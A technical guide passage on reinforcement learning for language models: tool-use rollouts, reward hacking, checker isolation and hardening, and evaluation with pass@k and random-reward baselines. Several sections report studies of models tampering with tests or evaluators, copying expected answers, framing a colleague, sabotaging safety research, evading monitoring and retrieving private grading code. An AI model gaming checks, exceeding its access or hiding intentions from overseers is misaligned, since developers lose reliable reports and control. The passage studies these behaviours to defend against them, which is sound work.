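| Average reply length | Length triples within a few steps | Possible collapse later | Lower the learning rate in stages |
| Share of truncated replies and of replies with a final answer | Truncation passes 10%, or final answers become rarer | Runaway length | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then add interruptions or raise the length limit |
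| KL divergence from the starting model and scores on other tasks | Divergence grows and other scores fall | Loss of earlier abilities | Lower the learning rate, then try a weak KL penalty |
| Validation success rate against compute | The curve flattens near its fitted ceiling | The recipe is close to its limit | Try a larger batch, longer replies or a larger model |

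## Letting the agent run code while protecting the checker

An agent that can run code can solve problems that would be too laborious to work out in prose, and training can teach it when to use code. But it can also act on the files and programs around it, which may include those that determine its reward.

### Several turns in one rollout

In a multi-turn rollout, the policy writes until it calls a tool. The environment runs the call and appends the result, and the policy continues. The state is the problem and everything written since, including any tool results. An action is the text the policy writes before the environment next responds, and an observation is what the environment sends back.

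The probability of a whole rollout $\tau$ depends on both the policy and the environment:

$$P(\tau) = \prod_k \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\,P_{\text{env}}(o_k \mid s_k, a_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is the state before action $a_k$, and $o_k$ is the observation that follows it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the $\pi_\theta$ terms in that sum depend on the weights. The gradient therefore comes entirely from tokens that the policy wrote. The training program enforces this with a loss mask, which is 1 for the policy's tokens and 0 for all others. In this example, the policy makes the mistake of returning the first ace to the deck and then corrects it:

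| Text in the rollout | Who wrote it | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| What is the chance that two cards drawn from a full deck are both aces? | Problem | No |
| Each draw has a 4 in 52 chance. `print(round(4/52 * 4/52, 4))` | Policy | Yes |
| `0.0059` | Python | No |
| That puts the first ace back. The second draw has a 3 in 51 chance. `print(round(4/52 * 3/51, 4))` | Policy | Yes |
| `0.0045` | Python | No |
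| Answer: 0.0045 | Policy | Yes |

Without the mask, this successful rollout would make the policy more likely to write the two printed numbers itself, which could teach it to invent results instead of waiting for them. The policy still reads the masked text, so it can learn to respond to an observation. The mask should also apply to any other quantity the update rule computes from the tokens, such as a rollout's length or GSPO's ratio for the whole reply.

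### Sharing one reward among many actions

The checker accepts the final answer in the example, so under GRPO all of the policy's text gets the same positive advantage, including the mistaken program. This tends to correct itself over many rollouts, because rollouts that start with the right program succeed more often. But the more actions each rollout contains, the more rollouts it takes to distinguish useful actions from harmful ones.

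A common adjustment is to discount an action's reward once for each action that follows it. With a discount of 0.9, the three actions in the example would get 0.81, 0.9 and 1 times the reward. The correction then gets more credit than the mistake, but only because it came later. A pointless second program would likewise get more credit than a good first one.

Multi-turn training often collapses, and papers disagree about the main reason. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studied mathematics, programming and a simulated shopping site, using models with up to 7 billion weights. It attributes the collapse to credit assignment that ignores how the rollout moves from one state to the next. *RTPO* (2026) attributes it to a mismatch between generating rollouts and training on them, and combines a remedy for that mismatch with separate credit for each turn.

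*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) found that plain reinforcement learning can make control tokens, which give tool calls their structure, far too likely. The calls then lose their structure, and training collapses or stops improving. Alternating between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning worked better than applying both at once.

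*ARLArena* (2026) lists invalid actions and rare rewards among the causes, and recommends combining sequence-level clipping, careful advantage design, and filtering of problems during training. These resemble the remedies for single-turn training. Each of these explanations could be right for some tasks, so it makes sense to log the share of valid tool calls alongside the reward. *T²PO* (2026) also found leading methods unstable across the random seeds that set up the environment, so one successful run is weak evidence for a method.

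### Learning to call Python

*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) introduced ZeroTIR, which trains models to use Python for mathematics with rewards based only on the outcome and no examples of tool use. When the model opens a code block, the system lets it finish the block, runs the code on a separate server, appends the output and resumes generation. Once the model has used all its calls, it receives a notice that no more are available.

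The researchers started from Qwen2.5 models that had only been pre-trained. Code use fell at first, then rose along with the reward. The 7-billion-parameter model eventually used code in 89% of its replies. It averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, compared with 39.1% for SimpleRL-Zero, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained without tools.

The table gives closer comparisons, using an average over MATH-500 and six sets of competition problems. The models in the first two rows could make up to 20 calls, and those in the last two up to four.

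| Model size and training problems | Average without code | Average with code | MATH-500 without code | MATH-500 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, ORZ-57k | 10.6% | 17.2% | 55.8% | 62.6% |
| 7 billion, ORZ-57k | 18.9% | 31.0% | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion, DeepMath | 22.3% | 32.1% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| 32 billion, ORZ-57k without code and DeepMath with it | 35.9% | 38.2% | 90.6% | 89.4% |

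For the larger models, the gains came entirely from the competition problems. Many of these problem sets are small (the AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points). The models in the 32-billion-weight comparison were also trained on different data. With a limit of two calls, the 32-billion-weight model averaged 34.2%, below the model without code.

Although ZeroTIR allows many code calls, over 90% of the correct replies that used code ran it only once. The researchers suggest that the policy's early code was too poor for several calls to help, so it learned to make a single good call. ZeroTIR is therefore better evidence that a policy can learn to turn a problem into a program than that it can learn a long series of actions.

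The limit on calls during training should roughly match the limit in use. Models trained with up to eight calls gained the most from a high limit at test time. They beat models trained with two by more than ten points on AIME problems when both could make 16 calls, but could do slightly worse when only one was allowed.

### What the reward teaches when the agent has the interpreter

Loong's trainable agent reasons in prose, while the executed answer comes from a program, which has the advantage of running as code. Most of that advantage disappears if the agent can write and run an equivalent program. The reward then mainly trains the agent to understand the question, express it as a program and interpret the output, with little incentive to get better at doing the calculation itself.

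Training a model to solve problems with code is right if it will have an interpreter in use. A financial assistant should compute a loan schedule with code, since its users gain nothing from seeing it do the arithmetic itself. Formulating the problem can still be difficult. The software company Turing built an environment for agents that schedule meetings and reported about 90% success when tasks gave the exact calendar identifiers, but about 40% when they described the calendars in ordinary language.

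Unaided reasoning is the better target if the model will work without tools, or if the problems are exercises meant to build habits for questions that a program can't answer. For example, Zeng and colleagues' sorting problems would teach an agent almost nothing if it could call a sorting function. ZeroTIR's tests of its tool-trained models always allowed at least one tool call, so they don't show whether unaided reasoning improved. A developer who wants both abilities could withhold the interpreter on some training problems and test the model with and without it.

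Adding an interpreter also changes which problems are useful for training. Some problems that the policy rarely solved in prose become trivial, so the developer needs to measure success rates again. And if the program behind the executed answer is based on a misreading of the question, the agent's own program may easily contain the same mistake and earn the reward.

### A common interface for environments

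Environments differ in their actions and rules, but a training program can control them all through a common interface. The open-source project OpenEnv provides one, which its maintainers describe in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026). The training program calls `reset()` and `step()`, as in CAMEL-AI's *SingleStepEnv*, and can also call `state()`. In the word game Wordle, an action is a five-letter guess, and the observation marks which letters are right, misplaced or absent. The target word stays hidden on the server.

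Some OpenEnv environments also offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call outside software. The training program controls episodes through one interface, and the agent calls tools through another. This separation also helps security, since the agent does not need to reset its own episode or read the environment's hidden state.

A well-built interface can still deliver a bad reward. In one OpenEnv environment, a model writes code for an image of a pelican on a bicycle. The structural checks rewarded shapes that resembled a bicycle even when the model hadn't learned to draw the bird. Adding a judge that scored the image didn't help, because the scores gave that model too little to learn from.

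In another project, the reward was zero whenever the image took too long to render or the scorer was unavailable. Sergio Paniego, one of the maintainers, changed the code to return no score in these cases and left the affected attempts out of the update.

### When the agent can change the check

A model could exploit a flaw in the pelican checks through its drawings alone. An agent with access to the files may be able to do something more direct and alter the check itself.

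Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment to study this in *Countdown-Code*. The model plays the number game Countdown. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can edit both. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, while a separate check, hidden from the model, compares the answer with the original problem. A rollout counts as reward hacking if it passes the test but fails the hidden check.

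Khalifa's team first trained eight models with GRPO alone, and two of them learned to hack. The other six got better at the task.

They then tested whether supervised fine-tuning could change this. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept every solution that passed the test, as a developer relying on automatic filtering might. About 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept were hacks. After fine-tuning on this set, the six models started reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero. The rate then rose to between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, as hacks replaced correct solutions. It stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B, which was fine-tuned on the same data.

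Removing the hacks before fine-tuning kept Qwen2.5-7B's hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and its true success rate reached about 78%, the highest of any condition. For three smaller models, the researchers varied the share of hacks from 5% to 20% of a fixed 2,000 examples. Hacking started latest with the 5% share, though one model ended with a hacking rate of about 80% at every share.

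The habit also spread to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, a monitor model checked the solutions that passed the visible tests for cheating. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share it flagged rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. These solutions copied expected answers from the visible tests instead of changing the test, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than one trick.

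Telling Qwen2.5-7B not to modify the tests reduced hacking, but the strictest wording also drove its true success rate to zero. Lowering the reward for detected tampering worked better. Hacking stayed below 20% while true success continued to improve, and the largest penalty, 0.75, cut cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Even with that penalty, a hack earned 0.25, which is more than an honest failure earns. If tampering is easy to detect, as it is here by comparing files before and after, a developer could give it zero reward.

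*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment to study the effect of adding a reward for resembling demonstrations. Training with only the test as the reward soon led to hacking. With the added reward, hacking stayed minimal and accuracy was nearly as high as when training on the hidden check, even though 10% of the demonstrations were hacks.

A policy that shows little tampering early in training may still tamper later. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, a policy could overwrite its evaluator. Its first attempts to do so failed and it went back to ordinary solutions, but it later tried again and succeeded. This happened most readily when honest attempts rarely earned a reward. One small model ended up hacking in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. The researchers then identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, and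 reduced the advantage of rollouts that showed it strongly. This lowered hacking to 24.9% and raised the share of problems solved to 12.0%.

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

### Effects beyond the hacked task

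*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) found that models that learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes the hack as acceptable. The model still hacks, but it is less likely to misbehave elsewhere.

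Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They found that the models readily learned to hack, but that wider misbehavior was inconsistent. In one of the worst runs, the average rate of misbehavior across six tests was 12.8%, almost all of it from one test in which the model framed a colleague for a violation 65% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B showed little increase in the main experiment and a decrease in another.

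Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, described some ways to cheat, and repeated each training condition four or five times. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Training on a patched version of the environment led to less misalignment, as did inoculation prompting, though they note that the British team saw no measurable benefit from such prompts.

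They also tested whether a developer could prepare a model by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model seemed to adopt this view, but after learning to hack, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the model without them.

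In August 2026, Anthropic described a larger experiment in which it trained a large model on 80 of its own environments that it knew were hackable. In simulations, some of which drew on the OpenAI incident, the model attacked other computer systems, tampered with its reward and tried to get around monitoring. The same model before this training, and several released models, did not go as far.

The accompanying post, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage or attempts to gain reward beyond the current episode. This misbehavior was narrower than what the 2025 study reported. So there is stronger evidence that hacking can spread to new ways of gaining reward than that it makes a model generally malicious. Whether it makes a model malicious seems to depend on the model and the training.

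### Isolating the checker

The simplest defense is to keep the checker out of the agent's reach. The agent works in one sandbox. When it finishes, the environment copies the required output files into a fresh sandbox that contains the checker, and grades them there. The agent never has permission to write to the checker or its tests.

This defense depends on which files the environment copies. In one software-repair task, it copied the whole project folder, including the tests, so the agent's versions of the tests could replace the real ones. The repaired environment copied only the file the agent was supposed to change and used the checker's own tests.

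Network access needs similar limits. Anthropic asks outside groups that run cybersecurity evaluations to allow no internet access by default, keep access keys outside the sandbox, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the evaluation. It also advises them to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for another way to complete it. The prompt should include "You should not access the internet" instead of a claim that there is no access, which could turn out to be false. These rules suit training just as well.

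Anthropic does not report a measured effect for these rules, but Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark of tool-using agents in which hardening the environment reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. Such hardening includes restricting file access and checking intermediate steps more strictly.

### Attacking and repairing it before training

Isolation can't fix a checker that accepts bad outputs. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the checkers' code, and found successful exploits for 409 (22%). In the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0, the figure was 47 out of 89.

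They then built an automatic process for repairing such tasks. It separates the checker from the agent, running a known solution to find which files need copying. One model, the hacker, tries to earn the reward without doing the task, and another, the fixer, repairs any flaw the hacker finds. The hacker then attacks the repaired version, and the cycle repeats for up to 15 rounds. The hacker can read the checker's code, which helps a fairly weak model find flaws that a stronger one might exploit later.

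A repair can also make the checker reject honest work. Before accepting a repair, the process reviews the change, replays known solutions and has a model solve the task from scratch. In one case, the repaired checker passed all 11 replays but rejected the new solution, which needed a file that the new rules no longer copied.

The table shows results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks when GPT-5.6-Luna did the repairs and the stronger Claude Opus 5 attacked them. Each figure is a share of attempts.

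| State of the environment | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without hints | Attacks using known exploits | Attacks by an agent that can read the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Checker separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After repeated repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation blocked most known exploits but hardly hindered an attacker who could read the checker. Repeated repair helped against both, though later rounds helped less. Without separation, known exploits still succeeded 82.0% of the time after all the repairs. Without the tests on each repair, only 71.2% of honest attempts passed.

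The results were weaker on SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks from CAMEL-AI and others. After hardening, the success rate of attacks by Opus 5 without hints fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, and that of attacks by an agent that could read the checker fell from 98.9% to 74.2%. The pass rate for honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell, from 92.5% to 84.5%. A developer who generates many environments should therefore expect to discard some of them even after repair.

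### From attack tests to training

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues did not train a model in the hardened environments and left the effect on reward hacking and task performance to future work. Gupta and Joshi found audits of checkers for agents that work over many steps, but no studies of training with those checkers. Jose and Stastny's results with a patched environment are encouraging, but they cover one set of short programming problems and a few known hacks.

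An attack test can also overstate the risk in training, because the attackers were told to cheat and a policy usually starts without that aim. But it can understate the risk too, because a policy makes far more attempts and each success makes the next more likely. Across all three collections, 201 of the 295 tasks that Opus 5 could originally exploit without hints withstood three more attempts after hardening. But three attempts would miss an exploit that works one time in five about half the time. If one rollout in 100,000 found an exploit, a run as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with about 5.3 million replies, would reward it about 53 times even if learning didn't make it more common.

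The policy may also get better at finding flaws during training, so the developer should keep hardening the environments as training continues. The developer can pause at intervals, have the current policy attack a sample of environments, and withdraw any it breaks until someone repairs them. These test attacks should stay out of the training data, since Countdown-Code shows that very few examples of hacking can be enough to start the behavior.

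## Measuring what the model has learned

When the training reward rises, the checker is accepting more of the policy's replies to the training problems. Those replies may still be wrong, and the policy may be no better at anything else. Gupta and Joshi describe a run without reference answers that rewarded replies for matching the policy's own most common answer. The reward rose while the share of right answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

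Training scores can mislead even when the reference answers are correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and held back 821 others from the same collection. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the held-back problems.

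### Comparisons to make

The developer should score some rollouts from every checkpoint with a check not used in training, such as human labels or a longer test suite. A growing gap between this score and the training reward suggests that the policy is exploiting the training checker. If the developer picks the checkpoint with the best test score, that score is partly due to luck, so it is safer to choose on separate validation problems and to report the final checkpoint as well.

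Some test problems should be newer than the model's pre-training data, since the model may remember the answers to older ones. Others should be of kinds that training never included, like the 50 unseen environments in the RLVE experiments. Splitting the results by problem type also helps show where a gain came from. Gupta and Joshi cite an audio task where about two-thirds of the gain came from a single question template.

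Chance affects both testing and training. If a model with a true accuracy of 50% attempts each of the 30 problems in one year's AIME once, its score has a standard error of about nine percentage points. More attempts reduce this noise, though 30 problems remain a small sample. To find out how much the result varies between training runs, the developer has to repeat the training with different random seeds.

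Developers should measure the model's score before training as carefully as its score afterward. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model said to reason better after training should at least outscore the original model prompted with worked examples, which require no training. Developers should also test the method on more than one family of models, since nearly all the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

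### Success over many attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt, or pass@1, can't distinguish a model that occasionally solves every problem from one that always solves a few. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

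Suppose model A has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B solves the same 60% of the problems every time and never solves the rest. B scores 60% for any number of attempts $k$. A scores 5% on a single attempt, overtakes B at 18 attempts and reaches about 96% at 64. B is the better choice for a user who wants one answer. A is more useful when a reliable checker can pick out a successful attempt, as in proving theorems.

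In practice $p$ is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. The usual method is to sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts contains at least one success:

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If two of eight attempts are correct, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of those choices include no correct attempt. The estimate of pass@4 is therefore 1 − 15/70, or 0.79, whereas the simple formula with $p = 0.25$ gives 0.68.

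When $n$ equals $k$, the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1, which makes it noisy. This applies to the largest $k$ on the curves from Yue's team, because they sampled only that many attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256.

A large $k$ also makes guessing more successful. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked them at random would have a 64% chance of guessing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

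### Whether training adds abilities

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. They compared models before and after training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the untrained ones generally overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

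The table follows their GRPO run on the olympiad-style problems.

| Training steps | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 on the held-back problems and hardly changed pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, so the drop in pass@256 came mostly from continuing to train on the same 2,000 problems. Yue's team also compared six update rules. All six left pass@256 slightly above the untrained model's on MATH-500, and three did so on the held-back problems. This is evidence against the claim that RLVR always narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

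The problems each model solved are better evidence for their view. On AIME 2024, the untrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a set of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the untrained model solved all but one of those 20.

Few of these successes seem to be guesses. Yue's team removed 12 AIME problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning, then read the successful replies to the hardest of the rest. The untrained model had at least one valid solution on five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model on four of six. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's replies beat the untrained model at every $k$, presumably because those replies contained methods the untrained model lacked.

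Other researchers report that RLVR can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. After the long ProRL run, the model solved some problems that its starting model failed no matter how many attempts it made. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, a planned order of problems, can also extend a model's abilities. These findings conflict with Yue and colleagues' general conclusion that the base model sets the limit, but not with their data, which came from other models and tasks. Yue and colleagues also left open whether a model given more training could eventually overtake its base model.

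Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A policy gives some probability to every possible reply, so a "new" solution is one that was previously too rare to find. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, 1,024 attempts will almost certainly miss the solution, and training will almost never reward it. The success rate can still rise if training on easier problems builds a skill that the harder one requires. This requires problems of the right difficulty, which a fixed set of mathematics questions may not include.

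Some other results measure something different, although they look relevant. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic, and its reward rose above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Sixteen attempts are too few to show what the untrained model could do, and a Llama model trained the same way never passed that mark. Chae and colleagues tested models trained on problems they had written themselves. The untrained models did better at large $k$, but the difference was not statistically significant.

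*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, saved at different points before any reinforcement learning. Each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After training with correct rewards, the best runs from the two versions reached 8.5% and 55%. Starting accuracy is a poor guide to what training can achieve. But this result doesn't settle the dispute, because the version that reached 55% might have solved many more of the problems before training if given 256 attempts.

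On this evidence, short training runs in mathematics mostly make existing abilities more reliable, and longer runs on more varied problems can probably add new ones. The models in these studies had at most 32 billion weights. Leading developers now train much larger models for much longer, so these results don't show where the limit lies for those models.

### Gains from random rewards

A model's score can improve substantially even when its rewards contain no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 points. Rewarding each reply at random, with a 50% chance, raised it by 21.4 points. Rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding any reply with a boxed answer by 13.8.

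Random rewards make $J$ zero, so the policy should only have drifted. Llama and OLMo models indeed gained little or nothing from them, and some got worse. The Qwen model, however, gained 10.2 points on AIME 2024 with random rewards and 15.3 with correct ones. It gained much less on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. There, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

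The starting score is in dispute too. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, notes that critics put the untrained model's MATH-500 score at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. If the higher figure is right, random rewards added 6.5 points and correct ones 14.2. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format considerably lowers the untrained model's score. They think much of the apparent gain from training comes from the model getting used to the format.

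### Why random rewards can help

Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping strengthens habits the model already has. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel out on average while it stays within the clipping limits. Above the upper limit, only downward pushes take effect, and below the lower limit, only upward ones do. Tokens that are already very likely can never reach the upper limit, so they get the extra upward pushes but not the extra downward ones and tend to become even more likely.

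One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its replies contained code. These replies were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. Making the model start its replies with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

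Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. They found that it affected at most 0.2% of this model's tokens, and calculated that the random signal was at least 17 times as large as the effect of clipping. This comparison isn't decisive, because the random signal cancels out over many steps while a small bias adds up. Their training runs are more convincing, because the model often improved with clipping off and sometimes got worse with it on. Shao's team saw no such gain in their main runs without clipping, but with other seeds the model improved or got worse by chance.

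Wu and colleagues instead attribute the gains to contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pre-training. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.60% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.80%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model reproduced any. The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

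To test this explanation, Wu's team trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's performance. However, long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways besides being new, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers.

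Chen and colleagues think the strength of the model matters more. Suppose 14 of 16 replies to a problem are right. With a perfect checker, the rewards of these 14 would exceed the group average by a total of 1.75. With random rewards, the expected total is zero, a drop of 1.75. If only eight replies had been right, the drop would have been 4. But the stronger model loses less only because it had less to gain from a perfect checker. This helps explain why its training is steadier, but not why its accuracy should rise.

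Their experiments do show gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's replies improved on MATH-500 with random rewards, and the larger QwQ-32B improved when trained on AIME problems. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much, although it may also have been trained on the test problems. The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination, because Chen's team note that both the base Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

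Mao's experiments are better evidence that contamination can't be the whole explanation, because they used synthetic problems. They compared OLMo-2 at the end of its main pre-training with a slightly later version, which had begun training on more selective, task-focused data. Both versions learned from the same replies and random rewards. When the later version had written the replies, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

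The prompt also affected the results. Mao's team replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best score among 32 runs then rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. With random tokens alone, no run scored above 23%.

These best runs overstate performance, because nobody could pick them out without knowing the test answers. In one set of 16 runs with random rewards, the best reached 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points. A researcher who ran only one seed could have reported a large gain or none, depending on the seed.

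None of these explanations accounts for all the results, and several could be true at once. Contamination fits the sharp drop between old and new test problems, and existing habits fit the shift toward code. Whatever the cause, a developer can test for the effect by running the same recipe with random rewards and with rewards for format alone. The gain from correct rewards is much more meaningful if it clearly exceeds the gains from both of these runs.

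### Looking for side effects

Test scores cover only what the tests measure, so somebody should also read training transcripts, which are the full text of rollouts, including any tool calls and their results. A sensible selection is a random sample from each stage of training, plus rollouts from just before and after any sudden change in reward or rollout length.

A language model can read far more transcripts than a person can. Gupta and Joshi cite an auditing agent that had no access to the judge but flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited it. Another detector compared ten coding rollouts at a time instead of reading them one by one, which raised its F1 score from 0.45 to 0.63. But it scored only 0 to 0.4 on hacks that were apparent only from what the code meant. A monitor can also miss faults that the model being trained never mentions, as the one in Yan and Hewitt's experiments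 usually did.

Transcripts can contain reasoning that scores don't show. For example, a model might reason that answering a certain way during training would keep its goals from being changed. This wouldn't prove that the model acted on that reasoning. But if a model chooses its actions for their effect on training, its rewards become a less reliable guide to how it would behave outside training.

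The developer should also test general abilities, safety and ordinary conversation before and after training. Gupta and Joshi report that uncorrected checker errors cut one small Llama model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%. In another case, a strong judge rewarded the model being trained according to a rubric, a list of criteria for a good reply. Judges without the rubric preferred the original model's replies over the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

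Comparing results problem by problem can reveal losses that don't show up in an average. In one study of rewards based on majority votes, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Their pass@1 stayed level or rose because they solved the problems they could still solve more reliably.

### A reporting checklist

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol because few studies describe their checkers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. The checklist adapts their protocol and adds the prompt baseline, unseen problem types and side effects.

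| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| Reference answers | How many a person checked, and how many were wrong |
| Earlier fine-tuning data | Whether a trusted check filtered out wrong or dishonest solutions |
| Checker | Name, version and settings; how it extracts answers; the share of replies it can't judge; the checker used for the final tests, if different |
| Checker errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, with intervals, on the policy's own replies at the start and end of training; the results of attacks on any model-based judge |
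| Rewards without reference answers | How often the reward agrees with known correct answers |
| Training | A trusted score beside the training reward; the final and best checkpoints; the number of seeds and the spread between them; evidence of stability other than entropy |
| Ability | pass@1 and pass@k, with the number of attempts sampled; results by problem and by type |
| Baselines | The untrained model with a good prompt; the same recipe with random rewards and with format rewards |
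| Test problems | Results on problems newer than the model's data and on unseen types; how often the model can complete partial test problems from memory |
| Models | Results for at least two model families |
| Side effects | How many transcripts someone read and how they chose them; general ability and safety scores before and after training |
| Release | The code and the checker's verdicts |
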